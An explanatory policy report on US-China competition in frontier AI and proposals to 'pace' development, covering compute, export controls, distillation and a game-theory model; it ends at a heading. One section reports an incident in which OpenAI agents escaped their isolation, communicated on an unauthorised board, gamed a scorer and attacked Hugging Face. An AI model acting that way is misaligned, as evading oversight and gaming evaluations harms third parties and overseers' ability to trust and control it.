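# Keeping the US lead over China in AI while coordinating on safety: the conflict and the design of pacing arrangements

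## What does it mean to pace frontier AI, and who is asking for it?

The United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) models, and observers usually estimate the American lead in months. The US government wants to keep that lead. Since the summer of 2026, a large part of the American AI industry has also wanted a way for companies and countries to slow the development of such models together, in case full speed becomes too dangerous. People in the field call this "pacing the frontier". A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Pacing means deliberately developing frontier models more slowly than possible, and a pacing arrangement is a set of rules under which several companies or countries do so together.

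### How developers make a frontier model

Developers build frontier models from compute, data and algorithms. Compute is computing power, mostly from specialised chips. Data is the material the model learns from, including text, code, images and, increasingly, records of scored attempts at tasks. Algorithms are the training methods, and better ones produce a more capable model from the same chips and data. Training adjusts the model's weights, a vast set of numbers, until its outputs improve, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Inference, which means running a trained model to do work, also takes compute, so a company has to divide its chips between serving customers and developing the next model.

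The rest is labour, which *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic article by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). Automated AI research means giving this work to AI systems. Anthropic had already given much of it to its Claude models, which wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic also regularly tests how much a model can speed up a small training program. Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. On an open problem in AI safety, Claude agents closed 97% of the gap between a baseline score and the best attainable one, while two human researchers had closed about 23%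 in a week. But people had chosen that problem and written its scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

AI progress could accelerate because a better model does more of the research and so brings the next model sooner. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the limit on such gains. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest is unchanged, the whole goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, for example, the whole goes about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not push that past 5, because people would still do the remaining fifth at the old speed. At 95% the ceiling is 20. On this simple model, most of the acceleration comes late, as the last human steps disappear. Favaro and Clark write that Anthropic has already run into this limit, since human review of code became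 a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of it. If AI systems also took over the last steps and designed their own successors, which is called "recursive self-improvement", Favaro and Clark expect that the supply of compute and the discovery of more efficient methods would set the pace.

When the argument about pacing began, it was unclear whether the loop had started to raise the overall speed of AI progress. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, found mixed evidence. Anthropic's benchmarking put its recent Mythos models on a steeper trend, but the research group Epoch AI saw no speed-up in its independent benchmarks as of August 2026. IFP also says that full automation might only keep the existing trend going. By September, Anthropic's chief executive was convinced that progress had sped up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) gave the drastic speed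 of advance since about that summer as his first reason for wanting to slow down.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began launching tens of thousands of AI agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents, which act over many steps with little supervision, ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model. OpenAI later gave access to three outside investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had discovered a way to communicate. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. On 11 July the agents began an attack on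 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 of them took part before the attack wound down the next day.

Many of the agents had mistakenly received tasks with no valid solution, and they searched for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Nolan's Fortune report, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), described the attack as a theft of the test's answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that it served mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Their inquiry had limits, since they spent six days on OpenAI's premises, left much of the reading to AI agents that they call often unreliable, and gave OpenAI the right to redact non-public information. They say they disclosed any redaction that removed something important to their conclusions.

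OpenAI deactivated the internal model after the incident, which was not a full loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system. But according to Nolan, Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, so for a time OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

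### The statement of 28 July

A week after the disclosure, employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement, Pacing the Frontier (2026). Two nonprofits supported it, and Allwork.Space's *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026) names them as Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. The signers ask only that the US government back an international effort to build the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

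The signers start from the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. They cannot predict how much this would speed up progress, but they see a real risk that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them, and conclude that society may need "the option to buy time". They argue that no company or country can buy that time by itself, because each is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by pressing on although all would be better off if all held back. Washington could in principle end the dilemma among American companies by binding them all to the same rule. But no authority stands above both the United States and China, so each would need a way to check that the other had really slowed. Methods for doing this are called verification, and they are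 a large part of what the signers mean by technical tools.

The list of signers grew quickly. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on the first evening, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of these signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The programmer Simon Willison gave the total as 1,324 in early August. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, puts it at nearly 1,400 by mid-September. Signers were a small share of staff. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces an estimate based on LinkedIn headcounts that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

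The signers' seniority is more striking than their number. They include Amodei and several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki) and Meta AI (Shengjia Zhao), Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer (Jasjeet Sekhon), and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Mowshowitz found Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, to be the one frontier developer conspicuously absent.

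Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. Anthropic said that its own work on recursive self-improvement pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI's endorsement was more conditional. It said that acceleration "at some point in the future" may be so high that the world will need to pace it, and that it hopes to contribute to US government-led work. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that Meta declined CNN's request for comment and Google had not replied. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so it is hard to read the statement as a staff revolt against employers.

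So many people could sign partly because the text leaves so much undecided. IFP calls the term "pacing" vague and compatible with many policies. Leicht and Singer ask whether a "paced" developer would stay below some capability threshold, limit its compute, or shift resources from building new systems to deploying existing ones. In their June article for Anthropic, Favaro and Clark had written that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The signers address none of this, and they don't name the countries that would have to take part. Dean Ball, who signed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

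The statement also leaves the danger undefined. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, objected that "emerging risks" could mean anything from models that escape a test environment to the end of humanity. Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous and thinks this was necessary to get the signatures. That is a reasonable compromise for a request to prepare, but it means that nobody can treat the 1,400 signatures as support for any particular arrangement, or for slowing down at all.

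### Pause, pacing, delayed release and limits on automated research

People on both sides of the debate use "slowdown" for several different measures. One is a pause, which stops development for a time. In March 2023, Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many others called for a six-month moratorium on next-generation systems. Altman criticised their letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023). A company can also pause alone, as OpenAI did in July 2026. Favaro and Clark think this accomplishes much less because it mainly changes who leads.

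Pacing means slowing AI development without stopping it. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Avi Parrack (2026) defines it as running frontier research and development below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI, for example by capping the compute that laboratories spend on research. Amodei promises that under pacing "progress will still seem fast", and he rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Eli Lifland (2026), writing on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He and Amodei therefore disagree about how much time safety work needs, and Lifland thinks it needs many years.

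Delaying a public release restricts who may use a finished model. During the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, the rules that require government permission to supply certain technology abroad, and OpenAI had to split GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers after officials examined what it could do. Such a delay can keep a dangerous tool from the public, but it doesn't necessarily slow the developer, who can still use the model internally, including to build the next one. By OpenAI's account, the internal model in the Hugging Face affair was a research prototype that it never intended to release, so a rule about releases would not have covered it. IFP also sees a danger in a widening gap between the models a company runs internally and those everyone else can use, because the company could gain a great deal of economic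 or other power from it.

A limit on automated AI research is narrower than general pacing, and the signers' phrase "automated AI development" suggests such a limit. IFP proposes to specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and to set thresholds for them. Once a developer crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to shift compute and staff to deploying existing AI or to safety research. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. In June, Willison (2026) quoted a cruder version, in which the laboratory with the top-ranked model agrees not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else may. The person quoted, who does not want a slowdown, argued that the frontier would then by definition stop advancing. That does not seem to follow, because a rival with access to the best model could use it to build a better one. According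 to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, treats a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and the pacing of the frontier as separate principles for legislation.

### Staying ahead of China and coordinating with it

The first of the two conflicting aims is to keep American AI ahead of China's. Its main advocates in government are President Donald Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and House Speaker Mike Johnson. Trump showed no interest in pacing when laboratory leaders called for it in September, and Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge. The second aim is to be able to slow down together with China. Its supporters include the signers of the July statement, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the AI Futures Project, which is the most urgent about it. The lead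 lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws made a related appeal that did not extend to China. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, they called on the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework among themselves.

The aims conflict because a country that slows gives its rival time to catch up, and because inspections and shared safety knowledge can reveal what the lead consists of. Favaro and Clark favor caution, but they concede that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it simply let the least careful developers catch up. Many people hold both aims. Amodei wants to pace, but he also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". IFP recommends tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment to extend the American lead, and in the same proposals asks Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification.

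Chinese officials and commentators have so far seen little difference between the two camps. The foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September appeal as "fearmongering". In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, published in the state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) quoted Chinese experts who said that both the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse aim to contain China. Leicht and Singer doubt that Beijing's rejection is permanent and think it may soften if Chinese companies begin to see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

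## How large is the US lead, and how is it lost?

The American lead in AI can mean a lead in models, computing power or chip production, and these differ greatly in size. The capability lead is how far the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. The compute lead compares the computing power that the two countries' developers can use, wherever the chips are. The production lead compares the computing power of the AI chips each side makes, counting America's allies on its side. IFP estimates the production lead at 50 to 100 to 1, the compute lead at about 10 to 1 and the capability lead at about 8 months. Much of the advantage is therefore lost between making the chips and finishing the models.

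### How many months behind are Chinese models?

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), measures the capability lead with item response theory, a method from school testing. It treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimates every student's ability and every question's difficulty together. A model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

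*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*)),

so it has an even chance when its ability equals the difficulty. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To get a lag in months, it finds the American model with the same ability as a Chinese one and counts how long ago that model came out.

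In April 2026 CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested until then, with American models. V4 scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so V4 would fail more than nine times in ten on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. V4's closest American match was GPT-5, released about 8 months earlier.

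DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models that were only about 2 months old. This differs from CAISI's figure because the two used different tests. On public mathematics and science benchmarks, V4 was close to GPT-5.5. On a software test that CAISI had built and kept private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a partly private test of abstract reasoning, the scores were 46% and 79%. CAISI's figure deserves more trust because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen.

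Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) described a gap of around 3% in October as the lowest on record. These figures compare performance at one moment and don't convert into months. For example, V4 was only 6 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on one set of difficult science questions, although CAISI put it 8 months behind overall.

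Estimates of the US lead in months agree fairly well. Epoch AI, using its own index of many benchmarks, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The AI Futures Project puts the raw capability lead at 4 to 8 months.

China's lag in hacking seems to be shorter than it was. The best measurements are of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the strongest of these are Chinese. CAISI (2026) found in July that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in June 2026, matched an American model from December 2025 overall but one from February 2026 in cyber skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the same model 4 to 7 months behind the cyber frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure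 for the later GLM-5.3, so it is not clear that the gap is still closing.

In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party went further, writing that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Their main example is an American developer's report that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The lag in this example is still close to six months, but anyone can now download a model with this ability, and the committees say a user can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars in compute.

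Any estimate of the lead in months is hard to interpret, for two reasons. First, CAISI compares only released models, and American laboratories keep stronger ones to themselves, so the lead inside the laboratories may be longer. Second, the same lead in months is a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reports that the length of software task that models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, an 8-month lead means that American models can complete tasks four times as long as Chinese models can, compared with 2.2 times as long when the doubling took seven months.

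### From 50 or 100 to 1 in production to 10 to 1 in use

The production lead is so large because export controls cover the machines that make chips as well as the chips. China cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and it has trouble making the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls, cites an analysis of company roadmaps projecting that China's Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as America's Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those ratios, 25 to 1 and then 50 to 1, leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains from the controls, but its numbers fit IFP's range reasonably well.

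Chinese developers make up for weak production by using chips from the American side. IFP lists four ways in which they get them:

- **Licensed sales.** Washington has approved exports of some powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200.
- **Smuggling.** According to Anthropic, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.
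- **Foundries.** These are factories that make chips to other companies' designs, and a Chinese company can order from one through a front company in another country.
- **Overseas cloud services.** A Chinese company can rent American chips in a foreign data centre without importing any. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their main models this way in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites.

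The foundry route is little known but has probably been important. In 2024 it emerged that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made chips for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, a 2025 article, Lennart Heim estimated that Huawei obtained about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip) this way, with the combined computing power of about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Estimates of smuggling at the time ran to tens of thousands of chips.

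A small leak of American computing power to China can greatly shrink the US lead. Suppose the American side makes 50 units of compute, China makes 1, and nobody else uses any. The compute lead falls to 10 to 1 if about 3.6 of the American units go to China, giving it about 4.6 of the 51. That leak is only about 7% of American production, but it is nearly four-fifths of China's compute. If the production lead is 100 to 1, reducing the compute lead to 10 to 1 takes a leak of about 8% of American production, which is nearly nine-tenths of China's compute. This calculation leaves out older chips and other countries, but it explains why both sides care so much about seemingly small gaps in the rules.

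The tenfold figure is less certain than its frequent use suggests. IFP's only source for it is forthcoming work. Heim gave the same ratio in 2025. A study that Anthropic cites arrives at 11 to 1, but only if Washington tightens its controls. IFP thinks tighter controls could raise the ratio to well over 100 to 1.

Overseas cloud use was legal because US export law covered chip sales but not remote access to chips. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this gap, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill. The Commerce Department then used its own powers to issue an interim rule. Since 19 November 2026 the rule has required licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported that month. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot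 AI expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas cloud access entirely. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, writes that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation may leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. A nine-month lead would be only slightly longer than the one IFP already assumes.

A country with a tenth of the compute can still build an excellent model, because even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training any one frontier model. Heim compares such a country to a factory with fewer production lines, which can still make a flagship product but not as many of them. He therefore thinks total compute is a better measure of leadership than the quality of a country's best model, since it determines how many AI workers the country can run, including in AI research. Total compute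 also affects how much the United States could slow down without losing its lead. Heim forecast that China would match American models in 2025, which was too early by Epoch AI's measure, since on that measure every frontier model since 2023 has been American.

### Distillation, copied methods and stolen weights

Chips explain only part of why the capability lead is so short. Another reason is distillation, which gives a model some of the abilities of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. This saves compute because the stronger model's owner has already done the reinforcement learning, a compute-intensive stage in which a model learns from scored attempts. American companies forbid rivals to distill their models. According to the House committees, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers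 got around the ban with proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. The committees also found that American firms were helping to supply the data used to train Chinese models.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively concludes that distillation, which trains a "student" model on another model's outputs, shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. Developers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model with about 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But a small student learns much less than a large one. R1 scored 71.5% on a set of difficult science questions. When DeepSeek distilled it into a model with 32 billion parameters, the student scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than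 in ordinary use, and developers still need to do their own reinforcement learning to get reliable reasoning.

IFP cites an American industry estimate that countering distillation could add about 7 months to the lead. If so, distillation has cut a lead of about 15 months nearly in half. The companies behind such estimates want the government to act against distillation, and IFP doesn't explain how they got the number. Epoch AI's conclusion supports a substantial effect, but not this particular figure. Because the effect depends on the size of the student model, chip controls and action against distillation also help each other. A Chinese developer with fewer chips can train only a smaller student.

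Chinese developers can also copy methods. Some of these are algorithmic secrets that spread when researchers talk or change employers. Others appear in papers, or rivals work them out once they know that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Epoch AI doubts that copying favours Chinese companies much, since American companies read Chinese papers too, and a laboratory that learns a secret on the day of a release may still need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't copy everything.

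Better training methods shorten the lead even when nobody steals anything. IFP thinks training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. At a tenfold rate, Chinese developers with a tenth of the compute would be about 12 months behind if they learned every new method immediately, and less if efficiency improves faster. The measured lag is 7 or 8 months, which suggests that methods spread quickly and that distillation makes up for some of the missing chips. This calculation is crude, because compute also determines how many experiments a laboratory can run.

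Theft of a model's weights would differ from all of this because the thief would get the whole model at once. IFP thinks well-resourced state hackers can already do this and says AI companies cannot currently prevent it. It adds that no commercial AI data centre is close to Security Level 5, the strictest level in the research organisation RAND's guidelines. RAND estimates that a secure data centre for running models would cost $37–50 million for a trial facility and $277–345 million for a full-scale one. These are small sums for the largest AI companies. The risk is greatest for a model that can do AI research by itself, since a thief could use it to develop its successors. The thief would still need chips to run it, so the compute lead would keep some of its value.

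### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it one of the largest Chinese models yet. According to Fortune (2026), analysts had not expected China to produce a model as powerful as Anthropic's Fable 5 until early 2027. Fable 5 had come out 37 days before K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American officials had taken comfort in estimates of a lead of 6 to 12 months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

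The size of the US lead depends on the task. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked first in website programming based on people's preferences, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. But it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, far behind the best American models (The Decoder, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*).

In cybersecurity the gap was also wide. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The most cyber-capable models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards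 did not stop it from trying. The preliminary assessment gave no overall lag in months. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz put the model at least four months behind the frontier, with six as his best guess. On that estimate, K3 would be a strong result within the usual range and would not end the American lead.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Fable 5 and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. He presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into Moonshot's K3 model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). AI researchers disagreed about whether the dates allowed it. Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 for part of the 37 days between the releases of Fable 5 and K3, and Moonshot could hardly have trained a model of K3's size from scratch in that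 time. It could still have used Fable 5's outputs in the last stages of training, or outputs from earlier Claude models, which Anthropic had already accused it of distilling. Mowshowitz calls K3 "somewhat distilled", but other experts pointed to its own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

The White House says that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia's GB300, one of the most powerful American chips, through cloud services in Thailand. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan (2026) in *White House*. Even if the White House's account is correct, Moonshot may not have broken any export rule, since IFP cites the case as an example of access that was legal at the time. K3 is therefore better evidence of how much American compute Chinese companies could rent before November than of how much they stole.

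### Could the lead grow to two years?

IFP believes policy could extend the capability lead to more than two years in the best case, and Anthropic argues for a lead of 12 to 24 months. Both want to restrict chipmaking equipment further, stop smuggling and remote access, and counter distillation. IFP especially wants a China-wide ban on immersion lithography machines, which are an older type than extreme ultraviolet machines and which China can still buy for some factories.

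A US lead of more than a year seems attainable if the controls work, but a two-year lead would require nearly everything to succeed. IFP puts the present lead at 8 months and the gain from countering distillation at 7, which makes 15. It expects a compute advantage of over 100 to 1 to add "several months", which would have to mean at least 9 for the lead to reach two years. The crude calculation from training efficiency allows up to 12. But the gains overlap, because China would also benefit less from distillation if it had far fewer chips, and one successful theft of weights could undo them all.

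Automated AI research could also widen the lead without any change in policy. Epoch AI expects companies with the best models and the most chips to gain more from this automation than their rivals, even if the compute ratio between them stays the same. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

Critics of export controls reply that the controls push China to make its own advanced chips. If Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips freely, many would, and Huawei would have fewer customers to pay for its next designs. The controls protect Huawei's market and give Beijing a reason to subsidise the whole supply chain. Once China can make good chips in quantity, Washington will lose its main way of limiting Chinese AI and something it could offer in negotiations. Chinese developers may also learn to use chips more efficiently because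 they have fewer of them, as DeepSeek has done.

Anthropic answers that Beijing's large chip programmes began years before the controls and that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia. It also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. This doesn't settle the matter, because Huawei's output can grow quickly and still fall relative to Nvidia's, and nobody knows how much China would have built without the controls.

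The two arguments mostly concern different periods. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because China cannot expand chip production fast enough, but it is much less sure about the longer run. If AI research is automated within those years, as the leading laboratories expect, the controls will have protected the lead when it mattered most. The critics' case is much stronger if automation takes ten years.

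## Does guarding a lead make safety coordination harder or easier?

A longer lead would give the United States more time to slow down if its own models became dangerous. It might also make a joint slowdown harder to arrange, because China resents the measures that protect the lead and American leaders may not want to risk losing it.

### Why the Trump administration refuses to slow down

When reporters asked Trump about pacing on 13 September 2026, soon after Amodei and Altman had called for it, he said that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He did not rule out guardrails, but he said that "negative forces" were raising things that won't happen. He has also said that slowing down would help China catch up (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*).

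Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, gives similar reasons. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said that if China were to pull away in AI, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). He was talking about losing the race, not about any particular proposal for a pause, but anyone who believes this will refuse almost any pause, because no gain in safety could make up for even a small extra chance of losing.

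At a House committee hearing a week later, Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, suggested to Bessent that if nobody can control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), it may not matter whether good or bad people build it. Bessent answered that it does matter who holds the technology and that the United States must keep its lead, according to *美财长放话：这是反制中国的一种方式* (2026) from the Chinese news site 观察者网. He also said that AI companies can "stop any time they want to", as KTRH's *Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time"* (2026) reports. That is true of each company separately, but it doesn't address the July statement signers' call for a way to slow down together.

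The administration is willing to talk about safety but won't slow down. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with China the same week he defended the US lead before Congress.

### A two-player game

A simple game shows how much depends on the beliefs behind these statements. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race or to pace. Each would lose 100 points in a catastrophe, which has a probability of 30% if both race, 20% if only one does and 5% if both pace. A country that races alone also gains an advantage worth *V* points, and the other country loses *V*. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. The table gives the expected result for the United States first and China second.

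| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US paces** | −5, −5 | −20 − *V*, −20 + *V* |
| **US races** | −20 + *V*, −20 − *V* | −30, −30 |

If China paces, the United States gets −5 by pacing and *V* − 20 by racing, so it is tempted to cheat by racing when *V* is above 15. If China races, the United States gets −20 − *V* by pacing and −30 by racing, so the fear of being cheated is a reason to race when *V* is above 10. China faces the same payoffs.

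When *V* is above 15, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both race and each gets −30, although both would prefer the −5 each would get if both paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described, and neither country has a reason to keep a promise to pace unless something punishes the country that breaks it.

When *V* is between 10 and 15, each country will pace if it is sure that the other will, and race if it is sure that the other won't. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Pacing is the better choice if the probability that the other country paces is above (*V* − 10)/5, which is 40% at *V* = 12 and 80% at *V* = 14. Verification is especially useful in this range because neither country wants to cheat and each needs only to know that the other isn't cheating. When *V* is below 10, both pace even without an agreement.

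Both thresholds are proportional to the risk that racing adds. The temptation threshold is 100 times the rise in risk when one country starts racing (from 5% to 20%), and the fear threshold is 100 times the further rise when the second joins in (from 20% to 30%). If all the probabilities were a tenth as large, the thresholds would fall from 15 and 10 to 1.5 and 1, and almost any prize would be worth racing for. Doubling the probabilities would raise the thresholds to 30 and 20.

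Trump says the warnings concern things that won't happen, which puts the thresholds near zero. Bessent says nothing else would matter if China pulled away, which makes *V* enormous. Given either belief, racing is rational for the United States. Lynch's question raises a different issue, because if nobody can control the technology, the country that builds it first doesn't collect *V* at all. Arguments about whether to pace are therefore often about how dangerous racing is or how much the winner gains, and better evidence on either could change which game the two countries are playing.

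Verification can also help when *V* is above 15, if it works fast. Suppose the full prize is 30, but inspectors catch a cheater early and the other country starts racing again before the cheater has gained more than 12. The prize for cheating is then at most 12, and if the change in risk is otherwise the same, the dilemma becomes an assurance game.

### Protecting a lead can look like containment

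Even in an assurance game, each country has to judge what the other intends, and measures that protect a lead make this harder. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis described how steps that one country takes for its own safety make others less safe. The problem is worst when nobody can tell defensive steps from offensive ones and when attacking first brings an advantage. Chip controls are hard to classify as defensive or offensive because they keep dangerous capabilities from a rival and give American developers more time for caution, but also hold back Chinese industry, whatever Washington intends.

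The events of September show how guarding a lead conflicts with coordinating on safety. Three American security agencies accused leading Chinese AI companies of large-scale malicious distillation. At the House hearing, Bessent called distillation a polite scientific word for stealing and said it was an area where Washington could retaliate. The Chinese embassy replied that the accusation was groundless and that American companies also use the technique, as 观察者网 also reports. Within days, Bessent proposed in New York that the two countries warn each other of AI incidents. The American complaint may well be justified, but a Chinese official who heard both messages could reasonably wonder whether Washington wanted to make AI safer or to slow China down. A pacing proposal raises the same suspicion because it could lock in America's lead.

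Coordination is still possible. The talks in New York went ahead, and Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, agreed to continue them. But protecting the lead makes diplomacy harder, most of all when Washington presents a measure as punishment.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

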